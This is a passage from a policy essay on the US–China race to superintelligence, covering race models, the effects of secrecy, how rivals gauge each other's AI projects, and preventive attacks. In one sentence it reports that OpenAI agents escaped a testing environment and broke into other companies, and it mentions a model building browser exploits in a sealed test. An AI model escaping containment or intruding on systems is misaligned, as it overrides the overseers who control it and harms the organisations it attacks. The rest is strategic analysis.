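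The danger is now respectable enough to appear in the Party's leading journal, so it has become hard to argue that the idea of an intelligence explosion hasn't reached Beijing. But the essay doesn't prove that Xi believes in one, that policy has changed, or how such a belief would influence him. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both believe in an intelligence explosion, yet Aschenbrenner wants to win the race and Hendrycks wants to threaten whoever tries. A Chinese leader who took Qing Yuan's warning seriously would have new reasons both to cooperate and to hurry.

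He also might not trust Americans who share the fear. As recently as October, Thorbecke reported that Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A government can think a danger is real and still suspect the motives of a competitor who brings it up. Four days after the essay appeared, President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", which at least suggests that the two sides can now discuss the subject.

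### What a short lead is worth

Some sceptics would not be very worried even if China were racing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended tasks.

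If they are right, a lead of a few months matters less than racers think. Suppose an army needs five years to reorganise itself around a new kind of AI, and its rival gets the same AI six months later. If the rival can reorganise in four years, it will finish first.

Arbel and Tokson add that leads in AI tend not to last. OpenAI released its first model that reasons at length before answering in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. On this view, a developer that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. Arbel and Tokson concede that AI able to improve itself is the best argument for a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to hinder it. A writer for the Lowy Institute expects Chinese developers to follow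 closely if an American one reaches superintelligence, and points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

People who want to win the race have a good reply to some of this. By Amodei's account, progress has been drastically faster since the summer, and the leading companies keep their strongest models private, so competitors have less to copy. Some uses of AI also don't have to wait for institutions to change, such as finding software flaws, at which Mythos Preview excelled.

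The advances of 2026 greatly weaken the position of anyone who thought AGI was far away, including the Chinese advisers whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described in 2025. They are less of a problem for Kapoor and his co-authors, who already expected rapid progress and doubt only that it will change the world quickly. A short lead therefore seems most valuable in cyber operations, and much less valuable in anything that requires factories, training or new habits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has gone much further, claiming that it would be "all over" if China got superintelligence first, because it could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security experts find this very hard to believe.

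Anthropic's argument does not depend on China wanting superintelligence, and the AI+ Initiative does not rule out the hacking and surveillance that the company fears.

### Three different races

Much of the disagreement comes from using "race" to mean three different things. Companies are certainly racing. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Smith, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, 2026). The companies' executives have also called for a joint slowdown, which would make little sense if the companies weren't racing.

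States are racing too, in the ordinary sense that they compete for markets, military uses and influence. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the White House openly seeks dominance. This rivalry affects competition between companies. In The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), Ferguson argues that it largely explains why the US government leaves its companies unregulated, and that only an agreement with China could change this.

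The evidence that states are racing to superintelligence is much weaker. Nothing public up to December 2026 shows a Chinese state programme to build it first. American officials disagree. Bessent talks as if everything depended on getting there first, while the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Yet a government could enter this race without deciding to. If it protects companies that are trying to build superintelligence and lets them go as fast as they can, its rivals will have trouble distinguishing this from a deliberate race.

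If the sceptics are right that Beijing is not racing, Beijing would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence first, and Washington could test their claim by asking for that promise. But a promise that is so easy to make would be weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, and American negotiators would still need a way to check what Chinese companies were doing.

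## Whether secrecy makes developers take more risk

A developer that cannot see its rivals might cut corners for fear that they are ahead, or it might stay careful because it has no reason to think a gamble would succeed. Researchers have built formal models to find out which effect is stronger. The best-known early model suggests that not knowing rivals' capabilities is safer. In a later model, this depends on how much luck is involved, and in one from September 2026, hidden capabilities make restraint harder.

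### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

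A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The enmity between teams, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is 2, the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

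Armstrong and colleagues look for the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own choice, in each of three states of knowledge. A convenient example is two teams with full enmity and a *μ* of 2.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If two teams are both completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 55 percent, but a tenth of its victories end in disaster, so its expected payoff falls to about 0.49. Neither team therefore cuts corners, and the risk of disaster is zero. In general, each team's safety level is *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *μ* is the importance of capability, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams.

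If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team realises that it will probably lose, so it has little reason not to gamble. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), which is its capability divided by one plus enmity times the number of rivals. In the example this is half its capability, so an average team chooses 0.5. The more capable team still wins. Because winners are on average more capable than other teams, they also choose higher safety levels, and the risk of disaster is 33 percent.

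If all the teams know each other's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. With full enmity, the second team considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it drops all its precautions. The leader's lead then limits how safe it can be. If it is ahead by 0.5, its safety level is 0.5. In general, the safety level is the lead divided by enmity. A quarter of the time the lead is larger than 1 and the leader can be completely safe, but the average risk is 42 percent.

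More teams make this worse. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, for the same enmity and *μ*.

| What teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Adding a third team changes the result in the first row because each team then wins only a third of the time. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 38 percent, and 0.9 times 0.38 is slightly more than a third, so the team gains by taking the risk. A team that will probably lose anyway gives up less by making its own victory more dangerous.

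The model supports secrecy less than its reputation suggests, because most of the reduction in risk in the table comes from teams not knowing their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was realistic in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Frontier developers now test their models constantly, so the second and third rows are the useful comparison, and the difference between them is small. With lower enmity, secrecy can even increase the risk. If *e* and *μ* are both 0.5, two teams run a 78 percent risk when each knows only its own capability, against 67 percent when each also knows the other's.

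The number of teams has a much larger effect. With five teams, what they know hardly matters. In this model, fragmentation is a bigger problem than secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reports a similar result from a newer model, in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

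Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. A weak and reckless team is then less likely to win against more competitors. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, a third team cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.6 percent. But this happens only where the risk is already fairly low.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging projects and building trust between them, since lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. They also note that keeping information secret can make that trust harder to build.

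### How much luck is involved

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) keep most of the set-up but consider two states instead of several teams and let luck affect who wins. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, each state has an equal chance of winning. When *m* is extremely large, the state that is ahead always wins, as in the older model.

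Decisiveness, *m*, determines how much a state gains by lowering its safety level. Suppose two equally capable states are equally careful, and one reduces its safety level by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 55 percent if *m* is 2, and to 73 percent if *m* is 10. The model's equations imply that two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 2 divided by the product of *m* and enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they are completely safe when *m* is 2. Their safety level falls to 0.37 when *m* is 6 and to 0.22 when it is 10.

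Revealing capabilities can make states take less risk or more, depending on how close they turn out to be. If they learn that they are far apart, the laggard sees little point in taking risks and the leader has less need to. If they learn that they are close, both become reckless. In the main numerical example (an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44), it is safer for both states to know each other's capability when *m* is below about 6, and safer for each to know only its own when *m* is above that.

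This is because close rivals who can see each other's capabilities are the most sensitive to luck. They take risks when a tiny advantage could settle the race, and stop when it no longer could. States that know only their own capability don't know whether they are close, so they change their behaviour more slowly.

This makes the disagreement between the people who want to win the race and the sceptics more precise. People who expect a small research lead to decide the contest should worry about rivals comparing their progress too exactly, while those who expect luck, delays and slow institutions to make small leads less decisive should want more openness.

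Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to increase as a technology matures, as their main example, the atomic bomb, illustrates. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. They spent heavily on building one and went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller and some colleagues still had some worry that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities is most useful early in development and becomes riskier near the end. A government that wrongly thinks success is certain and close will take the same risks as one that is right about it.

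The paper also sorts historical races by how close the rivals were and what they knew. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans rushed to put their own satellite in orbit and did so four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its neighbours. But when the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, the United States believed it was behind and responded with a huge build-up. These cases illustrate the model rather than test it, and they are better evidence of how fast states raced than of which precautions they dropped.

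In the version described so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause one too, both sides become less careful, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This second version fits AI better, because every developer tests and uses its models long before anyone has won.

### Deploying when it is a losing bet

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is about when to deploy an AI, and it assumes that the AI is more likely to be safe after more research. After *τ* years of research, the AI is safe with probability *π* = 1 − exp(−*λτ*), where *λ* is the speed of learning. For example, if the remaining risk halves every two years, the AI is 50 percent likely to be safe after two years and 75 percent after four.

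Suppose the AI is worth 60 to whoever deploys it first, deploying it costs 10, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each side. Deploying after two years, when the chance of disaster is 50%, is worth −30 on average (0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10). Deploying after four years, when the chance is 25%, is worth 10 (0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 100 − 10), so a developer without rivals would wait.

If a developer's rival deploys after two years, the developer gets no prize but still faces a 50 percent chance of disaster, for an expected value of −50. Deploying first has an expected value of −30, which is still a loss but a smaller one.

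In symbols, let *V* be the value of the AI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* the cost of a disaster to each side, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the side that comes second. Then

- going first is worth (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, which is the leader's share of the expected prize, less the expected cost of disaster, less the cost of deploying;
- coming second is worth *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*, which is the follower's share less the same expected cost of disaster.

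The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better than coming second whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which is 20 in the example. But going first has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which is 120. The range between 20 and 120 is the paper's "suicide region", where a rational player deploys an AI despite expecting to lose by doing so. If the loss from a disaster were 200 instead of 100, the upper limit would rise to 220 but the lower limit would stay at 20, so the region would grow and nobody would be deterred.

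This result depends on comparing only two outcomes, going first and coming second. The paper deliberately leaves out a third, in which nobody deploys yet, because it treats the race as already under way and the rival's acceleration as the default. It distinguishes its case from a RAND model in which players can still choose restraint before the race starts and a bad enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable.

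The third outcome, in which both sides wait, makes a large difference. Suppose it is worth 0 and the rival waits with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth −50 × (1 − *q*), which is better than the −30 from going first if *q* is above 40 percent. If a disaster is worth −200, going first is worth −80 and waiting is worth −100 × (1 − *q*), so waiting is better if *q* is above 20 percent. A worse disaster therefore deters people from going first again, as long as the rival might wait. The race then looks much more like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

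Monitoring could help because a leader that can see its rival is years away from deploying anything has nothing to pre-empt, so it can wait until deployment is worth it. The paper predicts that reliable monitoring would restore patience in the early stages. Near the end, it predicts a sprint, because a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. Both predictions are plausible, but the paper argues for them in words and doesn't add monitoring to its equations.

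The paper proposes preventing the sprint by sharing the prize. If the loser got half, neither side would have reason to hurry. In the example, giving the loser about 45 percent is enough to delay deployment until the two sides' combined expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. But the loser would have to trust the winner to share, which brings back the commitment problem.

If a developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, it sees an extra benefit in going first, which the paper calls the saviour premium. The premium equals the harm from a disaster times the difference between the two sides' chances of building a safe AI. If a developer gives itself a 50 percent chance and its rival a 30 percent chance, the premium in the example is 20, because the harm is set at 100. In this case, greater harm gives the developer more reason to hurry, so an alarming accident could speed up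 the race by convincing each side that the other must not win. Secrecy about precautions encourages this, because it is easy to think poorly of safety work one has never seen.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In both models of corner-cutting, each side chooses a safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the best AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

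They compare racing at full speed with what they call pacing, in which the leading company stops at a certain point and waits for safety, or its rival, to catch up. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, only pacing is stable, and in between either can happen. So greater danger restrains these companies, unlike the players in the suicide region. A company that pauses can start again at any time, and its rival also wants to avoid a disaster, so pausing doesn't automatically give the rival the prize.

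The companies are still not very cautious. Suppose their profits would grow by 30 percent a year if both raced, and safety knowledge improves half as fast as AI can. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, both companies prefer pacing only if that risk is above 15 percent a year. This threshold is the growth in profits from racing multiplied by the fraction of full speed at which AI pulls ahead of safety, here 30 percent times one half. At a yearly risk of 10 percent, both would rather race, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that a company that cared about the harm to everyone else would pace more readily.

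They then suppose that rivals see a company's progress only after a delay, when it deploys a model. The longer the delay, the harder pacing is to sustain, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar problem with stopping altogether. When the danger is high, each company wants to stop only if the others do. If companies can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will give up.

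These results probably matter most for today's frontier companies, because they keep their strongest models in-house and use them to build the next ones. The delay may be more dangerous than Fudenberg and Koh assume. In their model, a hidden AI creates no risk until its developer deploys it, but the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July escaped from a testing environment.

### What openness reveals

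Developers can be open about some things and secret about others. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom assesses several kinds of openness separately and reaches a different conclusion about each.

He worries most about sharing methods, such as algorithms and source code. If everyone has the same methods, the leading projects will be closer together, and the leader will have too little time to pause for safety, which Aschenbrenner also thinks may be necessary. The leader also couldn't use a safe version that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one without losing its lead. Sharing methods also brings more projects to the frontier, which worsens the unilateralist's curse.

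Methods published long before anyone can build a dangerous AI would probably have spread by then anyway, so a project could start out open and become secretive later. But rivals would then have no reason to treat its early openness as a promise to share the benefits, and Bostrom considers that promise one of the main attractions of openness. Such a promise would make losing less frightening and make it less likely that a small group ends up controlling advanced AI.

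He thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders can be especially helpful with safety because people can test what their AI can do, but more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe.

He also welcomes openness about a project's goals and who controls it, because rivals who expect to benefit from its success have less reason to cut corners. In the race models, this corresponds to lower enmity. He is less sure about openness on capabilities. It would help governments and the public prepare, but he cites the result of Armstrong and colleagues as a reason it might also intensify the race.

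### Why the models disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whether developers choose once or keep responding to each other. In a race where each side chooses once, learning about a rival can only change how desperate a developer is. When developers keep responding to each other, they can also notice when a rival speeds up, and expecting to be noticed discourages all of them from doing so. The years of development before superintelligence look more like this repeated race. The last few weeks might look more like a single choice, if one deployment would decide the outcome.

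The effect of revealing a lead also depends on its size. Rivals usually take less risk when the lead is large and more when it is small, but hostility can change this. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Publicising the 12-to-24-month American lead that Anthropic hopes for would therefore make Beijing take less risk only if Beijing thought it could tolerate an American victory.

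In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader can also get the laggard to agree not to pursue a dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries. When winning is very valuable, this works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

Most of the models also assume that either all the rivals have a piece of information or none do. But a government or an independent auditor could see how close two companies are without telling either of them. It could then restrain both, and neither would learn that a small gamble might put it ahead. This would avoid the main danger of openness in the older models and keep some of the benefit of openness in the newer ones. Developers could share their safety methods and plans widely, keep the methods that make AI more capable to themselves, and show their capabilities to someone with the authority to enforce a limit. This arrangement is easier to imagine between American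 companies than between the United States and China, which have no authority above them.

### What the models leave out

None of these models has realistic numbers. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Google or how decisive a race to superintelligence would be, and a change in either can reverse the advice to reveal or conceal. The models are more useful for finding out what an argument depends on than for predicting the risk.

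The models also assume that information is true. Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the Americans planned accordingly. A developer can likewise exaggerate its progress to attract investors or hide it to avoid regulation. The models further assume that everyone agrees on what causes a disaster. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their work is, so the same warning might make one developer pause and another carry on.

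The models also have only one kind of player, but in reality companies and states compete at the same time. A foreign government may have copied the methods of a project that is still secret from domestic competitors, and none of the models covers that case.

The most serious omission from these models is war. Their disasters are accidents, and a player that falls behind can gamble or give up but can't attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention preventive attacks but set them aside. A company that sees that it is far behind might stop cutting corners, but a government in the same position might bomb a data centre because of the commitment problem.

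## What rivals can see of each other's AI projects

Governments usually know part of what a rival's AI can do, though the race models treat that capability as either known or unknown. Without the rival's help, a state can watch data centres go up, count chips, test published models, follow hiring and send spies. Hardware is often visible before a project has trained anything, but it is weak evidence of what the project will achieve. Anyone can test a published model, but by then its developer has usually had it for months. Only spies and leaks can provide information that is both early and specific, and no government can count on them.

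### Buildings and chips

Satellite images of a large data centre show its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which analysts use to estimate how much electricity it will need and roughly how many chips it will hold. The images don't show what the chips are used for, and the owner can switch them between training a new model, serving customers and running AI agents that do research without any change visible to a satellite. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, because the public has no other way to find out.

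Chips are even easier to count. The research nonprofit Epoch AI estimates how many each major designer sells and where they go, the kind of figures American analysts lacked for Soviet missiles in the 1950s. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in one quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the quarter before. Together, the 800,000 chips were as powerful as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

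The figures come out some time after the chips arrive, and they show where chips went rather than who uses them, so they can miss smuggled chips and the Chinese companies that train models in Southeast Asia. Raw computing power is also an imperfect measure of what chips can do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

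### From chips to capability

Analysts use a developer's hardware to estimate a model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They multiply the number of chips, the maximum speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer actually achieves, and the length of the training run. For example, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 32,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed do about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

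Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes how Epoch uses details of the hardware to estimate a figure that a developer doesn't report. Often Epoch has too little information to do this. In December 2026 Our World in Data noted that about half of Epoch's 1,102 notable models had no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

In 2026, Anthropic released figures that let outsiders check their estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that these estimates had usually been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time, and better algorithms had driven most of the recent gains. Companies generally keep such figures secret for competitive reasons,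 as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in ITHome's *Anthropic Says Most of This Year's Claude Models Used Less Than 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026).

Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, had guessed, partly from Anthropic's likely profit margins, that the company trained its Opus 4 models with about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, he lowered his guess to 25,000. He added that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

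Kaplan's statement is a reason to doubt estimates of a model's capability based on hardware, because capability depends on both computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms, and outsiders can see only the computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now. At that rate, a developer whose algorithms were six months ahead could match a rival with 2.4 times as much computing power, and a lead of about 13 months would offset the American advantage of about seven to one in chips. An analyst who had counted every chip in China could therefore still be badly wrong about how close Chinese developers were.

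Outsiders overestimated the computing power behind the released Claude models. Because they could already test those models, this led them to underestimate Anthropic's algorithms. If they made the same mistake about a secret project, they would underestimate the project. An analyst who thinks that a frontier model takes four times as much computing power as it does will dismiss data centres that are large enough to train one. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs less than 2 percent of the computing power that Broadcom shipped in that quarter, so there are many places to hide it. Other commenters in the LessWrong thread concluded that covert projects are easier than plans for an agreed pause assume.

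Nesov replies that this depends on which models are dangerous. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods are three times as efficient, a rival who has those methods still needs 10²⁶ operations to match it, and more to match its successor. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms. A chip count is therefore better evidence of how fast a project can improve than of how advanced it already is.

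Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that a state can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the production of uranium and plutonium, which needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions. Even so, inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, but physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, and nobody has found a comparable minimum for computing power.

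### Published models and test scores

Analysts can learn much more from a published model than from a building, especially if anyone can download the model. Epoch's researchers tested whether GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, could attack the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a sealed test environment and without human input, it built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each.

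Test scores are less exact than they look. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index, but still gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do this more aggressively than developers of closed models do, so downloadable models may be further behind than their scores suggest. Since the best downloadable models are Chinese, an American official who relied on the scores could think China was closer to the United States than it is.

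Scores also reach outsiders late. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but only from models that outsiders can test. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is well ahead of Anthropic's best public model, according to Synced's *Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curves* (2026). If the pace had doubled inside the company in August, an outsider who saw only released models might not have noticed before February 2027.

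Such delays shorten the response window, the time between a state detecting a rival's breakout and losing the ability to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated research to take months to years to produce superintelligence, so a six-month delay could leave plenty of time to respond or none.

Even figures from inside a company can be hard to interpret. On November 22, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The models' measured capabilities did not show a matching acceleration, and researchers don't agree on why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*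 (2026).

Kaplan's data show the opposite mismatch between loss and capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index because of improvements in later training. A spy who stole only the loss figures would have seen almost no progress in the Sonnet models and a sudden leap at OpenAI.

### Hiring and leaks

Because hiring comes before the work, job advertisements and the movements of well-known researchers can reveal a project's new direction early. A halt in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Today's leading American AI companies already publish little about their methods, so a similar halt would be harder to notice. The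 number of researchers is also becoming a poorer guide to a project's progress as AI does more of the research.

Leaks, such as the transcript of the DeepSeek founder's meeting with investors, can reveal intentions, which satellite images cannot show. But nobody can predict when a leak will come, and whoever leaks a document chooses what to include. The people quoted in it may also have reasons to exaggerate.

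### Missing a breakout or imagining one

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that deterrence by threat of sabotage (MAIM) requires governments to observe rivals' AI projects, which is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues allow. He worries that a government might miss a real breakout, for instance because its spies failed to notice that a rival had invented a much better model architecture. He also worries that it might act on a false alarm, and imagines American officials ordering sabotage after seeing China stockpile advanced chips, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

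Arnold wants intelligence agencies to watch algorithms, architectures and the efficient use of data as well as chips and data centres. His main evidence is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American developers and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with much less money and hardware than American companies were using, so anyone who watched only chips and data centres would have missed it. The recommendation is sensible, but R1 supports it less than it seems to, because DeepSeek had hidden little. A month earlier it had published a detailed technical report on the model that R1 was built from. American officials had mostly failed to pay attention, which is easier to fix than a lack of information.

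A government needs better evidence to reduce both false alarms and missed breakouts, because becoming more or less suspicious reduces one but increases the other. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is attempting a breakout. A sensitive alarm detects 80 percent of real attempts, but also goes off 10 percent of the time when there is none. When it goes off, the chance of a real breakout is only about 30 percent (0.04 out of 0.135). A stricter alarm might go off falsely only 2 percent of the time but detect just half of real attempts. Its warnings would be right about 57 percent of the time. If breakouts are rare, even fairly good evidence will produce many false alarms.

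Arnold expects rivals to make the evidence less reliable. A country that fears sabotage, unlike Khrushchev's Soviet Union, has a reason to look weak, and Arnold thinks China might spread false information to seem further behind than it is. American analysts who know this might distrust genuine signs of weakness too. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for AI-assisted inspections, but Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet and might not be ready in time.

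### How much China can see

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the opposite case. He writes that China has strong reasons to follow American AI closely, that it has capable spies, and that American companies probably won't be secure enough to keep them out. He also expects an intelligence explosion to be slow enough for China to notice, especially in its early stages. A sudden jump could still catch China unawares, but he thinks this would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady.

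Arnold calls security at American companies "shockingly lax" and thinks China can spy on American AI projects more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones. Chinese companies publish more of their models, but he expects the companies to be much harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. If he is right, the threat of sabotage would restrain the United States more than China, because only China would reliably know when to sabotage its rival's projects.

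Good spying would reveal how much of a company's research is done by AI on its own, which satellites and benchmarks can't show. The evidence is mostly internal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own report on the subject relies substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. A hacker with access to those files could know almost as much about this as Anthropic does.

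Good intelligence might still not be enough, partly because spies can't steal knowledge that the developers themselves don't have. Delaney concedes that predicting a new technology's effects is much harder than following its development. He adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could have excellent intelligence about an American project and fail to see why it mattered.

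Spying also carries risks. The access that lets a spy monitor a project can also let him copy it, which would speed up the race. A company that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell whether he came to watch, to steal or to prepare for sabotage. During the Cold War the superpowers tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying, but Arnold points out that botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalations, and that neither government may be as tolerant when it thinks superintelligence is at stake.

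### Many projects at once

Arnold counted at least a dozen American developers of frontier models in 2025, several more in allied European countries, and multiple companies in China. Each developer may have several sites, so intelligence agencies have to divide their staff among many targets.

More projects also mean more false alarms. If the stricter alarm described above falsely flags 2 percent of harmless projects each year, a government watching ten of them has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm. But more projects also make leaks more likely, because more people know secrets and more networks are open to attack. If each of ten projects has a 10 percent chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one leak is 65 percent.

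A leak from one company mainly reveals that company's progress, but a rival government wants to know how far the whole country has got. That depends on the leading project, which may not be the one that leaked. In 2024 an American agency could have had excellent sources inside Alibaba and still have missed DeepSeek's progress. Combining what is known about each company doesn't help much either. Even after OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their pretraining losses, outsiders couldn't compare them directly, because the companies measure loss on different data.

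A state that merged its AI projects would have fewer places from which secrets could leak, but it would have to move chips and researchers on a scale that rivals would probably notice. They could reasonably take this as a sign that the state had decided to race. If the projects stay separate, rivals are unlikely to see such a sign, because a company buying more chips to serve its customers looks much like one preparing a breakout. Even the company's own government may not know which it is doing.

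## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI project

A government that thinks a rival is close to a breakout can hurry its own research, steal the rival's model, negotiate or attack. An attack could range from sabotaging a training run to bombing a data centre. Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues also includes assassinating researchers. Any of these attacks would be preventive, since the rival may have no plan to strike anyone.

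### When an attack looks worthwhile

Suppose a government thinks its rival will gain a decisive advantage with probability *p*, and that an attack would prevent this with probability *s*. The government would lose *L* from the rival's advantage and *C* from attacking, including losses in any war that follows. On average, the government gains by attacking if *p* × *s* × *L* is more than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is more than *C*/(*sL*).

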